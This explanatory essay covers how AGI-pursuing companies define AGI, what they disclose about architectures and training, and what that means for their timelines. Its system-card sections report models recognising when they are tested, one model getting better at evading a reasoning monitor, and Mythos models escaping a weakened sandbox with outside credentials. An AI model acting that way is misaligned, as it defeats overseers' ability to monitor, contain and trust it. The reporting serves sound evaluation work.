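# Published technical plans of companies pursuing AGI, and what undisclosed architectures mean for their timelines

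## What a technical plan for AGI would have to contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. For years only a few researchers on the edge of the field used the term. Now several of the best-funded companies in the world, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, say that they are building AGI or something very like it. Since about 2024 they have been joined by many "neolabs", which are research-led start-ups that usually raise money before they have a product. The Economist counted 29 of them, slightly more than half of which had published code, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs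 and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

Some of these companies, or their heads, give a date for AGI but publish much less about how they will get there. The missing detail is sometimes a fair reason to discount the date and sometimes irrelevant. Judging which applies takes some groundwork, starting with a definition of AGI.

### What the companies mean by AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also calls the timeline to AGI uncertain, and promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so someone has to judge what counts as success and how soon it is likely before the promise applies.

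Google DeepMind defines levels of AGI by comparing systems with percentiles of human performance. According to a summary by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, DeepMind researchers set out five levels in 2023, the lowest of which ("Emerging") requires only parity with unskilled humans. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a much higher level, "Exceptional AGI", which performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on many kinds of non-physical task. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. A year later Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The 99th percentile of that sample is presumably a lower bar than the 99th percentile of people skilled at the task.

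Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the properties of "powerful AI" in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which appeared in January (Fortune, 2026). It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. It has every interface a remote worker has and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thinks it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

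The differences between these definitions matter more than most disagreements about timing. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had published a median expert forecast of 2050, conditional on AGI arriving this century, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute had asked about a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, so one could accept both its forecast and Brockman's claim.

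In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would reach two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which, for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that met the first definition should come close to meeting the second. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and some of that gap must come from the wording alone.

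A loose definition of AGI caused problems for OpenAI in its contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test for AGI changed. At first, the only definition was the one in OpenAI's charter. Then, according to documents the press obtained in 2024, the two companies agreed to define AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they made the remaining payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

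If a company names a year for AGI without choosing a definition, nobody can check its claim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists definitions by occupation, cognitive domain, autonomy and effect on the wider economy. Musser reports two other views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were already general, though not very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would want a system that learns far better from far less text.

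### How a present-day model comes about

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). An untrained network has random weights, so it produces noise.

The dominant structure is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the tokens before it, scores how relevant each earlier token is, and mixes their numbers into the token's own list in proportion to the scores. In "the council closed the bridge because it was icy", for example, the list for "it" can draw heavily on the list for "bridge". A second operation then transforms each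 token's list separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Pre-training sets the network's weights. Engineers run huge quantities of text through the network, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. They usually measure progress by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four on average (the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Doing this simple-sounding task well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Agüera y Arcas, in Musser, considers it special.

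Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, and a person, another model, or a program scores the attempt. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software.

A company could disclose three things about a model: its architecture, its training recipe and its weights. The architecture is the model's structure, including which components it has, how many there are, how large they are and how they connect. The training recipe is the data, the objectives, the order of the stages and the amount of computing power. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Two companies could use the same architecture with different recipes and get models of very different ability. A company that releases weights in usable form also has to reveal the architecture,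 because nobody could run the model without it, but it can keep the recipe secret.

### Six levels of disclosure

What companies have said about their route to AGI falls into six levels.

1. Goal. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, announces on its website "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh quotes it.
2. Research thesis, a belief about what kind of method will work. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems that learn from their own experience, according to FutureSearch, in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.
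3. Architecture. Thinking Machines has a model named Inkling, a mixture-of-experts with 975 billion parameters, which means that the network uses only some of those parameters for each piece of text.
4. Training recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025 how it had made its R1 model: a small set of worked examples, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then a further round of each.
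5. Code or weights. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, in October 2026.
6. Results that outsiders have tested. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it completed software tasks with 80% success up to a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes of skilled human work, a figure that the Forecasting Research Institute cites.

The levels are numbered roughly from easy claims to hard evidence, but companies do skip some. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners, gave OpenAI, Google and xAI no points for basic information about their models, which includes size and architecture. Outside researchers have still tested OpenAI's models, since testing requires only access. Companies can also release weights while disclosing little else. DeepSeek and Alibaba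 release theirs, and they scored 32 and 26 out of 100 on the index.

Some disclosures are partial. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no quantities. Axios noted that the company also told reporters the training run used more than 100,000 graphics processors, but calculating the total computation also requires knowing how long they ran and how busy they were.

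### What a plan needs before it can support a date

A plan for AGI has to describe the gap between a system that somebody has built, or could start building now, and the one the company has defined as its goal, and the work needed to close that gap. None of the six levels is a plan, because an architecture describes only the first system. A plan needs at least four things for a date to follow from it.

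A technical plan for AGI would have to list the unsolved problems by name. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses adapted human psychological tests to compare AI with a well-educated adult, shows what an entry might look like. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and long-term memory storage was among the worst deficits. If a company's route to AGI depends on solving that problem, its date for AGI is partly a guess about when somebody will solve it. If a company names no problems, outsiders cannot tell whether a new result is a step along its route or a distraction from it.

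It also needs an order of work, because the order affects how long the work takes. Suppose a company names three problems and expects each to take two years. If three teams can work on them in parallel, the work takes about two years. If each solution depends on the one before, it takes six. And if each problem independently has an 80% chance of being solved on schedule, the chance that all three are is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A team can therefore be confident about each step and still have only about an even chance of completing them all on schedule. Amodei comes close to giving an order when he describes a feedback loop. He says AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up the next generation of models, and that within one or two years a generation might build its successor on its own. He doesn't say which problems must be solved to get there.

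A plan would also need ways to measure progress towards AGI. OpenAI announced a scale for tracking its own progress in July 2024, though Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked in her headline where AGI was on it. More recently, the company published a record of how the perplexity of its pre-training has improved, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #196*, but nobody has established what perplexity would correspond to AGI. *A Definition of AGI* gives percentage scores that end at 100%, but these are easy to misuse. A straight line through the scores for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reaches 100% in early 2029. The projection holds only if long-term memory improves at the average rate of everything else, which is what is in doubt.

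Finally, a plan needs to name a result that its makers would accept as failure. Amodei's estimate of "as little as one or two years, or considerably further" fits every possible outcome. He also sees a very strong chance of powerful AI within the next few years, but if that is wrong, we will only know once those years have passed. An earlier test would be more useful. A company might say, for instance, that it has the wrong method if its systems cannot retain by a given month what they learned the month before. Shah and colleagues do something like this for safety. They list the assumptions behind their approach, including that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. A large jump under those conditions would show that assumption to be wrong, and they say they intend to keep testing their assumptions.

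Google DeepMind, for example, publishes parts of a plan while its parent company withholds the architecture. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, give the same tasks to people, and chart where the system falls in the human range for each. They deliberately assess what a system can do and leave open how it does it, so the scheme can be used without knowing the architecture. They recommend testing whole systems, including their tools, partly because companies often do not disclose the inner workings. The scheme is unfinished because, by their own account, good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

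DeepSeek publishes its architectures and weights, so outsiders can study its models closely, but nothing in them implies a year for AGI. Amodei allows that powerful AI may have a different architecture from today's language models, or consist of several models working together, so his date cannot rest on one particular design.

The table classifies twelve companies by the highest level each had reached as of October 2026. The last column covers only each company's leading system or main line of research; OpenAI, Google and xAI have also released weights of smaller or older models.

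| Company | Highest level reached | Basis | Architecture public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside-tested results | GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* | No |
| Anthropic | Outside-tested results | METR's measurement of Mythos | No |
| Google DeepMind | Outside-tested results | Independent benchmarks of Gemini | No |
| xAI | Outside-tested results | Independent benchmarks of Grok | No |
| DeepSeek | Outside-tested results | Independent benchmarks of its open-weight models | Yes |
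| Thinking Machines | Outside-tested results | Benchmark score for Inkling (FutureSearch) | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Outside-tested results | Benchmark score for Beam 1.0 (FutureSearch) | Yes |
| VERSES | Code | AXIOM, a system that learns simple games | Yes |
| AMI Labs | Architecture | Yann LeCun's world-model design, older than the company | Yes, in outline |
| Ndea | Research thesis | Neural networks that guide a search for programs | No |
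| Ineffable Intelligence | Research thesis | Learning from experience instead of human data | No |
| SSI | Research thesis, barely | Mission statement and its founder's interviews | No |

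## How OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI came to withhold their architectures

OpenAI and DeepMind used to publish most of their research, including the designs of their best models, but no longer do. Anthropic and xAI, which are younger, have never fully described a leading model while it was new. OpenAI's change of policy is the easiest to follow because the company explained most of the steps in writing.

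### OpenAI from its founding to GPT-3

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015).

Six months later, OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals, signed by Sutskever, Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and said it wanted to share its plans along the way. The first goal was a metric for how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal across many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. All the environments would use the same format for observations and actions, so a single agent could attempt them all. The other goals were a robot that does basic housework, an agent that carries out complex instructions and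 asks when they are unclear, and a single agent that can solve a wide variety of games.

This is closer to a technical plan than anything in OpenAI's recent launch announcements. It includes a way to measure progress and names some unsolved problems. The founders wrote, for instance, that no promising algorithm yet existed for holding a conversation, and that their current ideas would not be enough to reach their long-term goal. But they did not say what order they would work in, give any dates, or specify a result that would count as failure.

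The plan also went out of date quickly. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that around 2017 the company became convinced that computing power drives progress in AI. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned for and concentrated on a few methods that improved with scale. Robotics was one of the projects that led to this conviction, but in retrospect Pachocki considers the early language work the most notable. Progress on the household robot would therefore have been a poor guide to OpenAI's overall progress.

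OpenAI first warned in its 2018 charter that it would publish less. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The charter does not mention commercial competition as a reason to publish less. In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress in written testimony that the company's contributions included new algorithms and the associated code (Clark, 2018).

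For two more years OpenAI continued to describe its largest models in full. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3 with a table of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest has 96 layers and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. The table also gives the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. A second table lists the sources of the training text. About 60% of the text processed during training came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that people had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. The paper also disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much.

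OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, but a well-funded rival could have built something very similar from the paper. Several people who co-wrote the paper later founded companies that publish less. Dario Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, and Sutskever founded SSI.

### GPT-4 and the two reasons for silence

OpenAI stopped disclosing its architecture in detail in March 2023, with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Its charter had already raised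 safety five years earlier, but competition was a new reason.

OpenAI promised to give more technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of openness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a related arrangement, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models from a secure site inside the company. Their remit is safety, so the public may learn more about how the models behave without learning how OpenAI builds them.

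The most informative part of the GPT-4 report is about prediction. The researchers trained a series of much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss (the logarithm of perplexity), C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Since b is negative, the loss falls as computation grows, but never below c. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. With models that used up to a thousandth of the computation, the researchers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Those predictions were accurate at most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

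The horizontal axis of the published chart sets GPT-4's computation to 1, so readers can see that the method worked but not how much computation GPT-4 took. OpenAI could use such a curve to forecast the loss of its next model before training it, while outsiders could check only that it had once made a good forecast. Even OpenAI could not forecast everything. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

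### An open model beside a closed one

In August 2025 OpenAI again published a full architecture, this time for two models whose weights it released. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger one as a mixture-of-experts with 36 layers, each containing 128 small parallel networks called experts. For every token, a router scores all 128 experts, picks the four with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters, about 4%, for any given token. Its layers alternate between attention limited to the 128 most recent tokens and attention to the whole text, up to 131,072 tokens.

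OpenAI discloses much less about the training. It gives the processor time, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but describes the amount of data only as "trillions of tokens". It says that the reinforcement learning used techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models, but doesn't describe them in any detail. Two days later, OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-5, without a comparable account of its architecture.

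| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Described in full | "Transformer-style" | Described in full |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | 117 billion, of which 5.1 billion active |
| Training data | Five sources, with amounts and shares | Public and licensed data | Text only, "trillions of tokens" |
| Hardware | V100 chips | Withheld | H100 chips, 2.1 million hours |
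| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

OpenAI explained the release of gpt-oss-120b mainly in terms of risk. It cannot withdraw an open model or add safeguards later, so before releasing it, the company trained private versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even these did not reach the "High" level in its safety policy. In most of the biological tests, other companies' open models came close to the dangerous version without any such training. The released model approached o4-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, on standard benchmarks, so the company was publishing the design of a model close to its commercial products in capability but less capable than the best of them.

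### DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI

DeepMind built its reputation on papers in scientific journals. *Nature* published its papers on an Atari-playing system in 2015, AlphaGo in 2016 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 in 2021, the last with code. In 2022 DeepMind still published the size, layer count and training data of its language model Chinchilla. By 2024 the company was more guarded. It published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code, which it released six months later for academic use, after other scientists had complained.

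In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers had to pass a stricter review, and those on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. The staff said the aim was to protect Google's position against its competitors. The company replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. It has kept publishing on safety and measurement, including Shah and colleagues' paper on AGI safety that same month and Burnell and colleagues' proposal for measuring AGI in 2026. Google's reports on its Gemini models sometimes name the general type of architecture (Gemini 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts transformer) but leave out the numbers.

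Anthropic had disclosed much less to begin with. Its first papers, in 2021 and 2022, gave the sizes of research models of up to 52 billion parameters, but it has never published the size or layout of any Claude model it sells. It explained in a 2023 statement of its views on AI safety that it generally does not publish work that makes AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It does publish a great deal on how to make models safe and how they work internally. In 2024, for example, its researchers identified millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They reported studying a layer about halfway through the network but did not disclose how many layers it had.

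The record looks much the same for the newer Claude models. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic names broad categories of training data, such as public internet text, private datasets and synthetic data, but calls the mix proprietary.

Musk, who had signed OpenAI's 2016 goals, founded xAI in 2023. In March 2024 the company released the weights of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters that uses two of its eight experts for each token. It said almost nothing about the training data. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2, a year after that model's launch, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk has said xAI's policy is to open a model once its successor is mature, so outsiders eventually see the architecture,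 but only when it is old. xAI published a short model card for Grok 4 some weeks after the launch, mainly about safety.

### What a system card contains

Companies now usually accompany a major release with a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the sections on alignment and on monitoring the model's reasoning run for about fifty pages. None of the first ten sections is devoted to architecture. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether Astra respects warnings, whether it admits that a search tool is broken, and whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test.

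Other documents about Astra add a few details. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* places the training run at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written to comply with European law, shows that Astra is not an adjusted version of an earlier model. OpenAI released two cheaper models the same month, and its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says it trained them with "similar methods" to Astra's. As with gpt-oss and o3, OpenAI describes one model's training by referring to another model whose methods it has not published.

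*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a still newer card, for GPT-6.2. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released outside the company to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning.

Anthropic's cards also report results that a reader can use without knowing how many layers a model has. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026 and share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is not supposed to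 leave. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Both new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. This evidence bears directly on Amodei's short timeline, which depends on AI speeding up AI research. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because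 incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Both judgments are the company's own, though METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 supported the one about research.

The companies have also become more open about their concern over distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported on their protections against it when they released their latest models. Distillation was one reason OpenAI hid the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, when it released its first reasoning model in 2024. According to Pachocki, the main reason was to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable, since that training might teach a model to hide its intentions. Both reasons concern the model's reasoning rather than its architecture.

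### "Grown more than designed"

Pachocki's essay also suggests that the undisclosed architectures might explain less than one would hope. AI, he writes, "is grown more than designed". It comes roughly from repeating a simple optimisation step many times with enormous computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the resulting system, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and sees the new algorithms of recent years largely as discoveries made while scaling up.

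If Pachocki is right, a complete diagram of GPT-6 Astra would show what OpenAI trained, but not why the model has the abilities it does. He is describing his own company's strategy, and outsiders cannot check his account against Astra, though they can check it against the models OpenAI has documented.

The GPT-3 paper supports his view fairly well. Brown and colleagues chose the exact number and width of the layers to make it easier to split the work across processors, citing earlier research suggesting that these choices have little effect on the loss within a broad range. Total size mattered much more, and its effects could not always be predicted from the table. In a test where the models had to supply the last word of a passage, giving them a few worked examples first lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. The researchers had to run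 the models to discover this difference, because all eight had essentially the same design.

It is even harder to infer the ability of gpt-oss from its design. Users can set the model to reason briefly or at length. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest, with the same architecture and weights and without tools. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to use a long chain of thought, and this is the part of the model's development that it described least.

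Architecture still matters, however. If computing power drives progress, a design that gets more out of each chip, such as one that uses four experts out of 128, brings progress forward. Architecture also affects whether people can supervise a model. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading their chains of thought, which works only if the important reasoning happens in text. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because the models have become much smarter even without writing their reasoning down. Don't Worry About the Vase's *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, says that he was responding to leaks about changes to the architecture, and that the leaks had briefly made the problem look even worse than it was. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the design.

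## Companies with a research thesis and no published architecture: SSI, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop

Three new AI labs, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop, have raised more than $10 billion between them without releasing a model. Outsiders therefore can't test their work as they can test the products of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The public has to judge the three labs by a mission statement, some interviews and announcements, and a paper published before the company it best explains was founded.

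### SSI's mission and its money

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). In its founding statement, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it intends to build superintelligence without selling lesser products along the way. It treats safety and capability as technical problems to solve together, and plans to advance capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The founders expect to need "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs", but they don't name any or explain how they would tell whether safety was still ahead.

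The statement is 223 words long, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. SSI discouraged its staff, then about 20 people, from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. One person told the Journal that job candidates had to leave their phones in a cage that blocks radio signals. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's and that it showed early signs of promise.

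SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation most reports put at $32 billion. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that Nvidia added $5 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to about $8 billion. FutureSearch puts the headcount at around 50, so SSI has raised roughly $160 million per employee.

### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Sutskever gave the fullest public account of his thinking in a November 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved their models mainly by making them larger. He thinks another age of research is now beginning, "just with big computers," as CTech quotes him. In his view, making models 100 times larger would help but would not transform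 everything.

His main reason is that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. In the interview, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best at it with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme, which would explain why a model can excel on a test and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

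He also wants systems to keep learning after deployment. He describes such a system as a "super intelligent 15-year-old" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). It would know little at first but learn to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one, as people do. A knowledge test would be a poor way to recognise it, because the system might do badly on its first day and very well a year later.

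FutureSearch disputes the thesis, arguing that investors in neolabs must expect language models to plateau, and that every such prediction so far has been badly wrong. Sutskever's claim is weaker, since he accepts that scaling will bring further gains. The disagreement is over whether those gains will produce a system that learns as people do, and several more years of improvement might not settle this.

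Patel asked how to make models generalise better. Sutskever replied that he had opinions, but that this was one of the machine learning ideas people no longer discuss freely. So he has named the problem SSI's approach depends on but withheld his proposed solution.

As of July 2026, SSI had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame (2026). It has published no architecture or benchmark scores. It has also announced no milestones between its founding and superintelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is early or late.

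### What Nvidia's inspection can tell the public

Nvidia invested in SSI after "obtaining rare access" to its research, according to the companies' joint announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). SSI also gets access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which should increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia said SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the joint announcement mentions none.

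Xataka concludes that Nvidia would not have invested so much without reasonable certainty that the work was going somewhere. This is some evidence, because Nvidia employs people who could recognise a hopeless idea. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needs, and Globes thinks that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying them. Suppose SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia kept 70 cents of each dollar as gross profit. Nvidia would recover $3.5 billion even if the research failed, so it would need much less confidence than an investor with nothing to sell. (The sum flatters Nvidia's position if it could have sold the same chips to someone else.)

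The public also doesn't know what evidence Nvidia saw. SSI might have shown it a curve fitted to a series of small models, like the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss, which would be fairly strong evidence that the method improves with scale. Or it might have shown a good result from a single small experiment, or an argument on a whiteboard. Sutskever's remark suggests that SSI had not yet tried its method at large scale, where many promising methods do worse than expected. The announcement gives no evidence about when SSI will finish.

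### The rumoured model and test-time training

In August 2026 several people hinted that SSI was about to release something. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that its first model would arrive that month. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year, but didn't name the company. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), connected these hints to a post by Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, who had heard that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Curran called this unverified.

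Globes went further, citing unnamed experts who described a model that updates its weights while it reads a document. It also quoted a researcher in Toronto who had tried an impressive model from a company the researcher did not identify. Sutskever did not comment. No release followed in August, and FutureSearch, in an assessment updated in October, still described SSI as deliberately shipping nothing. As of early December 2026, SSI had not released or documented a model. The rumour is unconfirmed, and two of the people behind it work for firms that profit if SSI's value rises.

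The method in the rumour is real, however, and researchers have published on it since 2020, usually under the name test-time training. An ordinary language model keeps its weights fixed once training ends. It can use a document that someone gives it, but only while the text remains in its context, the stretch of text it can attend to at once. With test-time training, some of the weights keep changing as the model reads. In the simplest version, each new piece of input triggers one small update:

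W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

Here x_t is the new input and W is the set of weights that may change. The loss ℓ measures the model's error on a task built from the input alone, such as predicting the next word. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets the step size.

A toy model multiplies its input by a single weight, currently 1. Given an input of 2, it predicts 2, but the correct answer is 6, so the error is 4. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate η of 0.05, one update raises the weight to 1.8. The model would now predict 3.6, which reduces the error to 2.4.

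Yu Sun and colleagues applied the idea to images in 2020. Before their network classified a photograph, they trained it to predict how far that photograph had been rotated, which made it more accurate on blurred or noisy pictures. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tried the idea on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. They turned each puzzle's examples into a small training set by hiding one at a time and by flipping and rotating the grids. They trained a small number of added weights on this set before the model answered. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 53% on the public validation set, up to six times the accuracy of comparable models without this step.

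Arnuv Tandon and colleagues came closest to the rumoured system in December 2025. Their transformer attends only to recent text but keeps training on next-token prediction as it reads, which stores a compressed version of earlier text in its weights. At 128,000 tokens, it predicted text about as well as a model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. It was much worse than the full-attention model at finding an exact string in the text, because compression loses detail. This is a reason for caution about the Toronto researcher's claim that the mystery model knew everything he or she had written in 15 years.

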